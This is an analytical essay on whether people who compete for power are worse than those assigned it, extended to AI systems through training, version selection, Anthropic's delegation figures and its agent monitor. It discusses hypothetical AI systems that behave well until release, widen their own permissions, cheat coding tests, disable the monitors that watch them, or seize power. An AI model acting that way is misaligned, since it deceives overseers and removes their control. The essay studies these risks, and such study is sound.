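Applying for power usually means competing for it, and the competition may change people before they hold any power at all. The standard formula for the gap between holders and non-holders can be extended to include this. What follows is a reconstruction, not an established result. Write Y(c, h) for a person's conduct, where c is 1 if the person has competed for power and 0 if not, and h is 1 if the person holds power and 0 if not. The gap between winners in office and people who never competed is then the sum of three differences:

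E[Y(1,1) | winner] − E[Y(1,0) | winner], the effect of holding power

E[Y(1,0) | winner] − E[Y(0,0) | winner], the effect of the contest

E[Y(0,0) | winner] − E[Y(0,0) | other], the selection effect

The invented example from the start had a gap of 20 points, 8 from holding power and 12 from selection. Suppose that 22 percent of the winners would behave badly if they had competed but held no power, and 15 percent if they had never competed. The 12 points then split into 7 from the contest and 5 from selection itself. A lottery among the same people would remove the 7 points from the contest but not the 5 from selection.

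An experiment can isolate the effect of competing for power. Researchers would have half of the participants compete for a leading role, then assign the role by lot in both halves, regardless of who had won. Any difference between the leaders in the two halves would be an effect of having competed. A third group of leaders, chosen because they won, would show what winners' traits and their belief that they deserved to win add. The researchers should tell the leaders chosen by lot how they got the role, since people who wrongly think they won may act like winners.

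In the gallery experiment and one of Scholl and colleagues' experiments on sharing information, managers believed they had earned their role through a leadership questionnaire. Neither experiment shows that such managers reliably behave worse than their subordinates. But nobody in either experiment had beaten a rival or risked losing the role, and the subordinates had heard the same story about the questionnaire, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feeling that one deserves the role.

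The way contests pay gives a clearer reason to expect them to encourage cheating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest worker solves ten problems, while a rival also solves ten but claims fourteen. If each problem earns a fixed amount, the honest worker still gets paid for ten. If only the winner gets paid, the honest worker gets nothing, and anyone who expects rivals to lie has a reason to lie as well. Houdek quotes a similar point from an experiment on tournaments, that lying makes honest work relatively less valuable and that expecting others to lie reduces its value further.

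That experiment is also evidence about who enters contests. Participants did number puzzles, with opportunities to cheat, and then chose between a fixed payment per puzzle and a winner-take-all tournament. Dishonest participants were more likely to choose the tournament. A real contest for power may therefore attract people who are willing to cheat, as well as put pressure on honest entrants to cheat. Both effects would make the winners worse than average, and an observer who saw only the winners could not tell how much each contributed.

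### Whether secure power would improve people

One argument in a 2026 debate about who should control very powerful AI is that competition causes most of what people attribute to power. Its premises are that nearly everyone wishes others at least slightly more good than harm, and that circumstances shape both how people act and who they become. Past rulers' circumstances were bad because they had rivals, could lose their lives along with their thrones, and were surrounded by people with reasons to flatter them. On this view, the historical association between power and cruelty comes largely from fear and struggle, and from ambitious people being somewhat worse than average to begin with.

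The argument implies that someone whose power nobody could take away, who had so much wealth that generosity cost almost nothing, and who had an honest and extremely capable AI adviser would gradually become a better person. It still includes a 1 to 10 percent risk of a very bad outcome, mainly because the person who gains control might be truly sadistic. The argument is about humans in charge of AI, so it would apply to an AI in charge only if an AI's character responds to safety and comfort as a person's might.

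The first half of the argument, that contests make people worse, is plausible because tournaments reward lying. The money games are evidence against the second half. They gave power by lot to people who had not competed for it and could not lose it before the session ended, and these people still used it to take from others. In Cox and colleagues' common pool game, the kings took heavily from the other players even though generosity would have cost them little.

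Short experiments on students who are not living in abundance cannot refute a claim about what decades of reflection in abundance would do. That also leaves the claim with little evidence behind it. The strongest support in these experiments is probably the gallery managers' slightly stricter attitudes, but those managers were not secure rulers, since they held a role with a stated responsibility in a study run by someone else.

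The argument also overlooks that a ruler whom nobody can remove has less to fear but cannot be held to account. King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where he had to deal with a parliament. In the Congo Free State, which he ruled personally and without such limits, his administration used forced labour and extreme violence to extract rubber. A defender of the argument would say that he wanted money and that a ruler with unlimited wealth would not. That may be true, but the same man behaved far worse in the territory where fewer people could stop him. Removing competition might reduce one cause of bad conduct while strengthening another.

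### What the contest rewards

Some people want power in order to feel superior, while others want it to pursue a greater good. *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas* (Wolff and Keith, 2019) linked the first motive to selfish behavior in two studies but found no substantial link for the second. In one study, 201 people played a version of the board game *Settlers of Catan* in which using oil lets players expand faster but gradually ruins the island for everyone. Players who wanted power to feel superior caused more oil spills. In the other, a survey of 960 people, those with the same motive more often chose personal gain over preventing harm in hypothetical business decisions.

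These motives are self-reported, and people may not know or admit why they want power. Still, the finding fits what Kim and Guinote found about prestige. In both of their studies of real jobs, people with power scored higher on both prestige and dominance, by broadly similar amounts. But prestige was not associated with dishonesty, and in the gallery study it was associated with less moral disengagement. Workplaces seem to promote people both for being forceful and for being respected, and how honest their managers are will depend on which counts for more.

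Several studies suggest that the balance varies from place to place. Kim and Guinote cite research finding that dominant people rise most easily when groups compete with one another or when people feel they have lost control. Houdek cites a study in which people in corrupt countries preferred managers who viewed corruption favourably, and another in which people judged deceptive professionals in sales, advertising and investment banking to be more competent. Houdek expects such preferences to build up over time, because honest employees leave a dishonest firm and those who remain choose colleagues like themselves. However, Houdek knew of no experiment that had tested how people's expectations about future honesty affect which environments they choose.

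Group members' judgements in Wolff and Keith's game were less worrying. Players gave slightly higher leadership ratings to people who enjoyed being considerate and cooperative, and wanting power for superiority did not significantly affect the ratings. But players also saw selfish people as taking the lead, which indirectly raised those people's ratings a little. A group may therefore choose a different leader if it asks who seems to be leading than if it asks who has helped.

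Whoever chooses among applicants can also correct for who applies, or fail to. Zimbardo's team rejected most of the men who answered the prison advertisement and tried to keep the most stable. Carnahan and McFarland describe the opposite case at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees. According to the company commander's testimony, two ringleaders had asked to work in the block where the abuse took place because they had worked in prisons before. The commander, who had no such experience, agreed. He learned only afterwards that one of them had reportedly lost an earlier prison job over similar conduct. Many decent prison officers presumably seek such postings too, but the commander selected these two for their experience without checking how they had behaved in their earlier jobs.

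Who ends up in power therefore seems to depend more on the selection criterion than on whether people sought power. The evidence for this comes mostly from correlational studies and studies with small stakes, and selection is limited to the people who come forward. A contest that rewards forcefulness or undetected cheating should produce worse leaders than one that rewards a record of treating people well, even if the same people enter both. Kim and Guinote make the related prediction that power will be most closely associated with misconduct where people gain it by putting themselves forward or competing, and less closely where it rotates. But a criterion can also favour the wrong traits in candidates who never put themselves forward, if someone else compares them and keeps the one that scores best.

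## How an AI system comes to hold power

An employer gives an AI system power when it lets the system decide which job applications a person will read. The system did not seek this power; a developer trained it, and the employer bought it and put it to use. The bad record of human rulers may still be relevant to such a system, even though many of those rulers wanted power and fought for it.

### The argument from assigned power

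That conclusion takes several steps. The version below is a reconstruction, with parts that come from different people.

1. The AI system did not seek its position.
2. Much of the bad record of human rulers comes from who sought and won power.
3. Where the holder did not seek power, only the causal effect of holding it carries over.
4. So the record of human rulers overstates the danger from AI.

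Premise 1 describes how companies deploy most AI systems today. Cotra suspects that something like premise 2 is true, and Kim and Guinote drew a similar conclusion from their studies of dominance and cheating. Premise 3 applies the logic of experiments that assign power at random.

The money games count against premise 2. Students who had done nothing to become kings or leaders still took money from the others, so some of the bad record probably comes from power itself. Kim and Guinote's data also give the premise little support, because most of the link between senior jobs and dishonesty remained after they controlled for dominance and prestige. This evidence doesn't refute premise 2, because "much" is vague and nobody has measured the selection effect for actual rulers. But the argument justifies a discount only as large as that effect, and if Keltner is right that groups tend to give power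 to considerate people, it justifies no discount.

A different objection challenges premise 1, that the system did not seek its position. Bales describes a scenario in which people give AI systems control of important military and economic systems, and the AI systems then use that control to acquire wealth, develop advanced technology and seize political power. Premise 1 is true when the AI systems are first given control, but stops being true once they use it to gain more power. Bales doesn't predict this outcome, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Still, we can't infer how a system will gain further powers from how it got its first ones.

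The most serious problem is with premise 3, because someone can be selected for power without seeking it. An officer who needs someone to guard prisoners might pick the most brutal of a hundred conscripts. The conscript did not apply for the post, or even for the army, but the selection effect is as strong as if he had. Premise 3 would be true only if it were limited to holders who neither sought power nor were chosen for a trait that affects their conduct. The argument would then fail, because premise 1 leaves open how the developer chose.

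Someone could also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases a case for concern on the claim that capable agents have reasons to gain power whatever their objectives. Discounting the human record does not weaken that claim. Carlsmith also notes that even powerful human organisations are limited by human abilities and guided by human values in important ways. A cruel king needed soldiers and tax collectors who would go along with him. An AI system might need fewer such people, in which case the human record could understate the danger. At most, the argument gives us reason to discount the part of our worry that we inferred from human rulers.

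### Four questions about any holder of power

The contrast between assigned and acquired power combines several differences that usually go together in people but not in AI. Four questions help separate them: did the holder apply, who chose the holder, by what criterion, and could the holder's own traits affect the outcome?

| Holder | Did the holder apply? | Who chose? | By what criterion? | Could the holder's traits affect the outcome? |
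|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winner | At most by entering the draw | Nobody | Chance | No |
| Heir | No | Nobody, once the rules of succession exist | Birth | Hardly |
| Appointee | Sometimes | A superior | Whatever the superior values, such as skill or loyalty | Yes |
| Examined civil servant | Yes | Examiners | Marks | Yes |
| Elected leader | Yes | Voters | Votes | Yes |
| Usurper | No, the usurper seized the position | The usurper | Success against rivals | Yes |
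| AI system: abilities from training | No | The developer, through the training process | Scores in training | Yes |
| AI system: authority from deployment | No | The developer or a customer | Test results, cost, reputation | Yes |
| AI system: access that it takes for itself | No, the system takes it | The system | Whether the attempt works | Yes |

The question about traits decides whether a selection effect is possible. Only the lottery winner and the heir are more or less safe from it. Heirs are interesting for this reason, since they are the nearest thing in history to rulers picked by chance. A historian who wanted to know what lasting power does to people could compare first-born princes with the younger brothers who missed the throne. (It would be a rough comparison. The brothers had plenty of power too, and a boy who expects to be king grows up differently.)

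Whether the holder applied also matters because people who apply have selected themselves and often have to compete, which can reward lying. An AI system that receives authority from a customer avoids both self-selection and competition, but its traits still affect whether it gets the authority. The closest human equivalent is an appointee who did not ask for the job, such as a soldier whose commander promotes him, rather than the lottery winner or usurper that the words "assigned" and "acquired" bring to mind.

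It also matters who assigns the power, because they often don't have to live with it. Voters live under the leader they elect, so they have some reason to care how that leader treats people. An employer who buys a screening system probably cares mostly about its cost and the quality of the people it lets through, and may not consider how it treats those it rejects. Bales's basketball coach directs the players with their consent, but job applicants have consented only to being considered. In Bales's account, one thing that plausibly makes power over people illegitimate is that the holder could use it against their interests or without regard to them, which can be as true of assigned power as of acquired power.

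The three AI routes also depend on one another. A model that is good at finding security flaws has little power if it isn't connected to anything, and a weak model with the administrator's password can make only limited use of it. Abilities from training and authority from deployment together make up most of the power a system starts with and determine how much more it could take.

### Four ways to release a system

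Suppose a developer has trained 100 versions of a system and intends to release one. Suppose also, for illustration, that 10 of the 100 would misuse the authority customers give them.

If the developer picks a version at random, the chance of releasing one of those 10 is 10 percent. This case best fits the argument from assigned power, because the system didn't seek power and nobody chose it for its traits. But a random draw only makes the released version typical of the pool. If the developer's methods had produced 50 bad versions instead of 10, a fair draw would release a bad one half the time. The pool in the money games was ordinary students, and we know roughly how they behave without power, but we know much less about a pool of newly trained AI systems.

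Now suppose that the developer releases the version with the best score on a set of tests. If each of the 10 bad versions is *k* times as likely to come top as each of the other 90, the chance of releasing a bad one is

10*k* / (10*k* + 90)

With *k* = 1, the score is unrelated to misuse and the chance is still 10 percent. If *k* is 4, perhaps because versions that ignore rules finish more tasks, the chance rises to about 31 percent. If *k* is a quarter, because the tests penalise misuse, it falls to just under 3 percent. None of the versions wanted to win or, in the ordinary sense, competed. Premise 1 is true here, yet the selection effect can be large in either direction, so premise 3 fails.

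The case becomes harder to classify if the best scorer knew that the developer was scoring it. Knowing could make no difference, or it could make the system try harder. It could also lead a version that would misuse authority to behave well until its release, like a candidate who keeps quiet about unpopular plans until after the election. If all 10 bad versions did this, penalties for misuse would no longer lower their scores, and the chance of releasing one would rise from under 3 percent back to 10 percent.

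Only a system that behaves well *in order to* be released is seeking its position. A developer could compare how a version behaves with and without signs of a test. A difference would show that the signs affect its behavior, but not why. The system might be more careful in tests because it is trying to get released, or because its training made careful answers more likely when a prompt looks like a test. The developer should distrust the test score in either case, but premise 1 is false only if the system is trying to get released.

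The last case is a system that widens its own permissions after release. For example, a customer might give it access to one folder, and it might then make itself an administrator. The added power is acquired no matter how the developer chose the system, even if by lottery. This is true whether the system sought control for its own sake or only to finish a task that the permissions were blocking, because it sought power either way. Access granted by a software error would be different, at least until the system started to use the error on purpose.

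### Where assignment shades into acquisition

Most real changes in an AI system's power are less dramatic than that. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, can ask the user before it takes an action, but users can set it to approve everything automatically. According to a summary of Anthropic's research reposted by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, new users do this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent as they gain experience.

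The simplest explanation is that people come to trust the agent because it does good work. The agent would then have gained power through its own conduct, though not necessarily on purpose, much as a reliable clerk gets the keys to the office. Another possibility is a selection effect, in which people who don't trust the agent stop using it, so the experienced users were more trusting from the start. We can't tell from the two percentages alone which explanation is right.

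The same summary has some evidence that users still exercise control. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. On especially complex tasks, the agent pauses to ask the user a question more than twice as often as the user interrupts it, which returns some decisions to the user. An agent that asked less would make more decisions alone, even if nobody changed its permissions.

To tell assigned power from acquired power, it also helps to ask whether the holder would have had less power if it had behaved differently, and whether that fact influenced its behavior. A yes to the first question means only that the holder's traits affected the outcome, as they do for anyone promoted for good work. A yes to both means that the holder was seeking power, even if someone else formally granted it. The second question is often impossible to answer for people, since a clerk who likes the work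 and a clerk who wants the access it brings may do the same things. A developer has a better chance of answering it for an AI system, because the developer can tell some copies that good work will lead to wider access, tell others that it will not, and compare their behavior.

Power can also build up without anyone seeking it. Bales mentions, but sets aside as a separate problem, the possibility that people will use AI so widely that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or shape. Each decision to delegate could be sensible, and no system would have to seize power. The argument from assigned power does not rule this out, because humans can lose control without any ruler behaving badly.

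### How much one developer has delegated

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its work it delegates to Claude, its AI model. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes ways for the public to track how far AI is building the next version of itself. One is an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out.

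Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the index, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March, which is consistent with these figures. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

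These figures are Anthropic's ratings of itself, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. Anthropic also sells Claude, so a high figure is good advertising, although the company presents the numbers as a reason for more outside scrutiny. The 26 percent figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions, because a person may still have chosen the task and may reject the result. The rise in the figure is more informative than its level if Anthropic applied the same method in both months.

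A newer, narrower figure measures who wrote Anthropic's code, but not who decided what to build. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

Outsiders have had limited success in checking such claims. The AI evaluation organisation METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University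 research centre CSET, concludes that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

In the definition of AL4, "supervises" could mean anything from reading every line to glancing at the result. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study from inside the company, reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The study describes human attention as the bottleneck.

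Software therefore does most of the monitoring. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely overstep or that the monitor misses most cases in which they do.

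Anthropic assigned all of this authority, and none of these figures suggests that Claude sought it. It is less clear who chooses each new version. Rai reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to process training data and to automate evaluations and safety audits, and that each version helps to build the next, much as a retiring official might help to write the examination for a successor. If an AI evaluator happened to give better marks to versions that resembled it, its traits could persist from one version to the next without any version having sought power, and the developer would no longer be the only one choosing. The filing, as Rai reports it, contains no evidence that this happens.

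### A candidate that did not exist

Voters and examiners choose among people whose characters are already formed. The developer of an AI system compares versions by traits that training gave them, so it is partly choosing a candidate and partly making one.

We therefore can't learn whether an AI system tends to seek power from the fact that it did not seek its first position. It could not have applied before it existed, so even a system with a strong tendency to seek power would have got its first job without asking for it. When a person declines to run for office, that is some evidence that they may care less about power than those who run. Premise 1 sounds reassuring mainly because we are used to hearing it about people.

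The missing candidate also affects the three-part split of the gap between winners and other people, in which Y(*c*, *h*) stood for conduct, *c* for having competed and *h* for holding power. If training and testing are the AI system's contest, every version has competed. A developer can observe Y(1,1) and Y(1,0) by running copies of one version with authority and without it, whereas a person can't both hold power and lack it at the same time. This makes the effect of holding power easier to measure in an AI system than in a person, as long as the copies that hold it behave as they would outside the laboratory.

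It is difficult to define Y(0,0), the conduct of the same system if it had never competed. An untrained network produces only noise, so it has no conduct to compare. The developer could instead use a copy saved after the model had learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning. But such a copy can take on almost any character, and it isn't obvious which one counts as the system's earlier self. Without an answer, the effect of the contest can't be separated from the selection effect, and the useful comparison is between the released version and other versions that the developer made or could have made.

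Developers have much more influence over that comparison than voters have over who runs for office. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the worry that humans could become as dependent on AI as chimpanzees are on humans. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build new intelligent agents and give them power. Carlsmith leaves open whether this control will be good enough to get the results people want, and finds the analogy between evolution and current training methods "somewhat sobering".

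## When training counts as selection

People who complain that the wrong sort of person rises to power usually mean that somebody chose badly among existing candidates. The studies of dominance and dishonesty concern choices of that kind. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides which version of a system to release. By then, however, it has already changed the system a great deal through training, which people also describe as selection. The human evidence doesn't apply equally well to training and to the choice of which version to release.

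### Four processes that share a name

An employer choosing among five applicants decides who gets the job but doesn't change the applicants, so the employer can do no better than the best of the five. The employer also has to accept all of an applicant's traits. If the most experienced applicant is a bully, the employer can't get that person's experience without the bullying.

Natural selection works over generations and needs individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring survive. Biologists call these Lewontin's conditions, after the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as a bare minimum and uses a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to separate typical cases from marginal ones. Computer viruses are a marginal case, because the most infectious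 ones survive but many don't mutate. In natural selection, whatever leaves more descendants becomes more common, without anyone setting that criterion.

Most AI training uses gradient descent, which alters a single system many times. The system's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the system does on the training data, and the gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

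θ_new = θ_old − α ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random sample of the data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) describes it as starting from one configuration of the parameters and making small adjustments that tend to reduce the error. The process can get stuck where every small change increases the error, even if a much better configuration exists elsewhere. The result of training can therefore depend on the starting configuration.

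Reinforcement learning needs a different rule, because it scores what the model does without supplying the right answer. In a situation *s*, the model takes an action *a* with probability π_θ(a|s), and the scoring system returns a reward R. The simplest policy-gradient rule is

θ_new = θ_old + α R ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

The gradient now points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the reward decides how far the parameters move that way. (In practice, developers usually subtract an average from R, so that a below-average result makes the action less likely.)

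Suppose a coding model can respond to a failing test only by fixing the bug or by cheating, which here means writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. If it cheats with probability *p* and a single parameter controls the odds, the average push towards cheating is proportional to p(1 − p) times the extra reward for cheating. A model that cheats half the time gets a push about 250 times as strong as one that cheats once in a thousand attempts. A model that never cheats gets no push, however large the extra reward would be.

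Releasing one version and dropping the rest is again a choice among existing candidates. These candidates can be unusually alike, since some may be copies saved at different points in the same training run. The decision is also less final than hiring someone. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that companies also revise their training based on test results.

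### Selection inside a single system

Gradient descent looks the least like selection of the four processes, because it has no population of rivals, but there is a respectable case for calling it selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analyses a procedure that makes random changes to a network's parameters and tends to keep the ones that reduce the loss. When the changes are very small, the procedure is on average equivalent to gradient descent.

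*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classifies stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection on the parameters, because values near the optimum persist while values far from it keep changing. One objection is that the changes are not fully random, since the gradient biases them towards improvement. The paper answers that such cases still satisfy Lewontin's conditions, although we would not call them natural selection.

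Mallen and Shlegeris apply the idea to "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions and are more useful to consider than individual parameters. One of their examples, taken from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, is a pattern that makes a robot reach for trash whenever trash is in view. If reaching for trash earns a reward, training gives the pattern more influence over what the robot does. The competition is between patterns within one system, and one can gain influence without anything resembling ambition.

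Unlike the employer, who had to take the bullying along with the experience, gradient descent can in principle strengthen a skill and leave an unrelated fault unchanged, because the fault contributes nothing to the score. But tendencies in a network share parameters, so strengthening one may also strengthen another that doesn't affect the score. We can only find out how often this happens by experiment.

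### When human evidence would carry over

We can learn much about an AI system from the human evidence on selection only if the trait in question meets three conditions. The trait must vary between versions of the system or between tendencies within one version, it must help meet the selection criterion, and it must be associated with harmful conduct once the system has authority. Forcefulness in people probably meets all three conditions in organisations that promote forceful people, though its link with dishonesty is modest. For a trait in an AI system, each condition needs its own evidence.

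A calculation with invented numbers shows how the second condition works. Suppose that 10 percent of the variants of a system have some trait, and that a developer tests all the variants and keeps those that pass. Variants with the trait pass with probability *a* and the others with probability *b*. After *n* rounds, the share with the trait is

0.1aⁿ / (0.1aⁿ + 0.9bⁿ)

| Rounds of testing | Trait helps (60% pass, against 40% of the rest) | Trait hurts (40% pass, against 50% of the rest) |
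|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 46% | 4% |
| 10 | 87% | 1% |

The trait and the system's goals could be identical in both columns. Only the test differs, and it determines whether nearly all the surviving variants have the trait or almost none do.

Whether the trait's spread does harm depends on the third condition. Suppose that variants with the trait misuse their authority 30 percent of the times they could, and variants without it 5 percent. The average rate of misuse starts at 7.5 percent. If the trait helps variants get selected, the average rises to 8.6 percent after one round and about 27 percent after ten. If both groups misuse authority 5 percent of the time, the trait spreads just as fast, but the average stays at 5 percent.

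A developer could not manage ten rounds of choosing among whole versions. Only about 0.6 percent of the versions with the helpful trait would pass all ten tests, and 0.01 percent of the others, so the developer would have to start with 100,000 versions to have about 70 left. A developer with 100 versions can realistically run one or two rounds, whereas gradient descent can repeat its small adjustments many thousands of times. The formula doesn't describe those adjustments exactly, because they aren't pass-or-fail rounds, but a slight bias in the training score probably has more effect than an equally slight bias in the final choice.

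### Christiano's argument about influence-seeking

The tendency to seek influence might meet all three conditions. *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), compares patterns with this tendency to corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Machine learning searches through a very large number of policies, meaning ways of turning situations into actions, and keeps those that score well. At some point, the search will reach policies that understand the world in some detail. If one of these policies seeks influence, it will score well in training, because scoring well is how a system gets influence.

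Christiano adds that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. Influence-seeking might therefore be common among the policies that training could find. Whether capable agents have reason to seek power whatever their goals is a separate question.

Christiano also gives a reason for reassurance. Training gradually modifies policies that already work, so it might settle on one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if a later system still has an imperfect grasp of the goal, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a slightly better grasp would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard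 to prevent it.

Much of this argument shows only that training would fail to remove influence-seeking, not that training would favour it. A system that scores well because it wants influence doesn't, for that reason alone, score better than one that wants to do the task. In the formula, *a* equals *b*, and the share of systems with the trait doesn't change. The argument then depends on how common the trait is at the start, which nobody knows.

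Influence-seeking has an actual advantage only where the score differs from what the developer wants. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of faulty test cases. Whenever a test is wrong, a model that will do whatever the score requires earns more reward than one that follows its developer's intentions. They expect such mismatches to get harder to avoid as companies train on more difficult tasks.

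The trait could also be a handicap. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines the related possibility that a system will perform well in training specifically to gain power later. He calls such systems schemers. A schemer has to work out how good performance serves its long-term plans and watch for chances to escape or defect. That extra reasoning could reduce its performance, as in the right-hand column of the table, and developers could increase this effect by putting models under time pressure. Before a model understands that it is in training, it also loses reward whenever such a goal leads it to neglect the task.

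Carlsmith warns that arguments from the number of power-seeking goals can overlook how strongly training selects among goals. He still put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat more capable than humans, and trained by ordinary methods on varied, long tasks. That 2023 figure is a personal judgement, but it shows that someone can take the pressures against scheming seriously and remain worried.

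### Turner's reply about reward

Turner rejects the assumption, made in many arguments about AI training, that a system trained to get reward will come to want reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, he thinks that conclusion requires premises too narrow to apply to future systems.

In the policy-gradient rule, the reward R is only a number that sets how far the parameters move. The robot that reaches for trash needn't know that a reward exists. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to pick up the trash, which was probably something about trash. Mallen and Shlegeris, describing this view, write that reward "chisels" patterns into the system.

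Turner addresses a slightly different claim from Christiano's, since a system that seeks influence doesn't need to care about reward for its own sake, but the same reasoning applies. Training can strengthen a plan to gain influence only if the system already has some version of the plan, acts on it and scores well as a result. Mallen and Shlegeris believe that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning various kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

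This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for language models than for the robot. A language model has learned from human text, so it can produce a schemer's reasoning or a conscientious clerk's before reinforcement learning begins. Which one it produces early in training may therefore matter a good deal.

The writer Gwern has objected that reward is the target for many reinforcement-learning algorithms. That seems right for an algorithm that plans by predicting how much reward each option will bring. The simple policy-gradient rule involves no such prediction, so Turner's point holds for it, although a large enough network might learn to make the prediction anyway.

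Turner's reply shows that we can't conclude a system wants reward just because it was trained on reward. The system may still be unsafe to put in charge of anything, because training can strengthen a harmful habit as easily as a harmful goal. A coding model that has learned to cheat on tests will write bad code whether it wants reward, wants influence or merely has the habit.

A model's motives affect what it will do in new situations. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of system that could all achieve the highest possible score in their simplified picture of training. One wants reward or influence for its own sake, one is a schemer, and one has a patchwork of narrower motives that happen to produce high scores. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) argues that these would behave alike in training but very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable the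 systems that monitor it, whereas a system with a patchwork of motives for passing coding tests is unlikely to pursue a strategy it has never needed. The follow-up also notes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them. This is a large gap, because reflection could turn out to be the main influence on those motives.

### Training compared with evolution

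In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use natural selection as a warning about gradient descent. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that if even that much selection didn't produce creatures that care about what it selected for, we shouldn't expect AI training to produce models that do. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. The difference matters because a breeder who wants gentle dogs can look at the dogs and choose the gentle ones.

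In a later essay reviewing the book, Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not have made early humans care about reproductive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text before most of its other training. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model could know what honesty is and not care about it, but he thinks that having the concept so early makes honesty more likely to become part of what motivates the system.

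Carlsmith also notes that AI training can be much more intense and intelligent than natural selection, and can include deliberate searches for bad motives. Nobody tested our ancestors' motives during natural selection, but a competent tester could have discovered quite easily that they liked sex and food and did not care about their genes.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes other, less reassuring differences. It argues that love and friendship in humans depended on features of our evolution that gradient descent lacks. Current AI systems learn by solving artificial problems and imitating text, and have never had to find a mate or get along in a band of hunter-gatherers. If those pressures are why people came to care about one another, we can't assume that a trained system will care about anyone.

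The same reasoning also weakens the case for expecting AI systems to have a human desire for status. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, considers why superior intelligences might want to dominate us, and observes that alien minds would probably be products of natural selection, or of designers who were. AI systems also have evolved designers, but so do toasters, and we don't expect toasters to want power, so having an evolved designer is not enough reason to expect that desire. Evolved designers can pass on competitive habits through the text they write or the scores they set, and we can examine both directly.

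Despite these differences, Carlsmith thinks that the motives of systems built with current methods may well be strange, and that relying on such motives in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. (He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, and says that he speaks only for himself.) He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he doubts that motives that are strange in some respects must lead to disaster. His comparison suggests that evolution is a poor guide to which traits training will favour, and experiments on trained models are a better one.

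### How one bad habit can bring others

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training in one fault produces others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with code that contains security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

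In a comparison run, the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The broader misconduct did not appear, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. A likely explanation is that the first set of examples portrayed an assistant that deceives people, and the model learned to play that character more generally.

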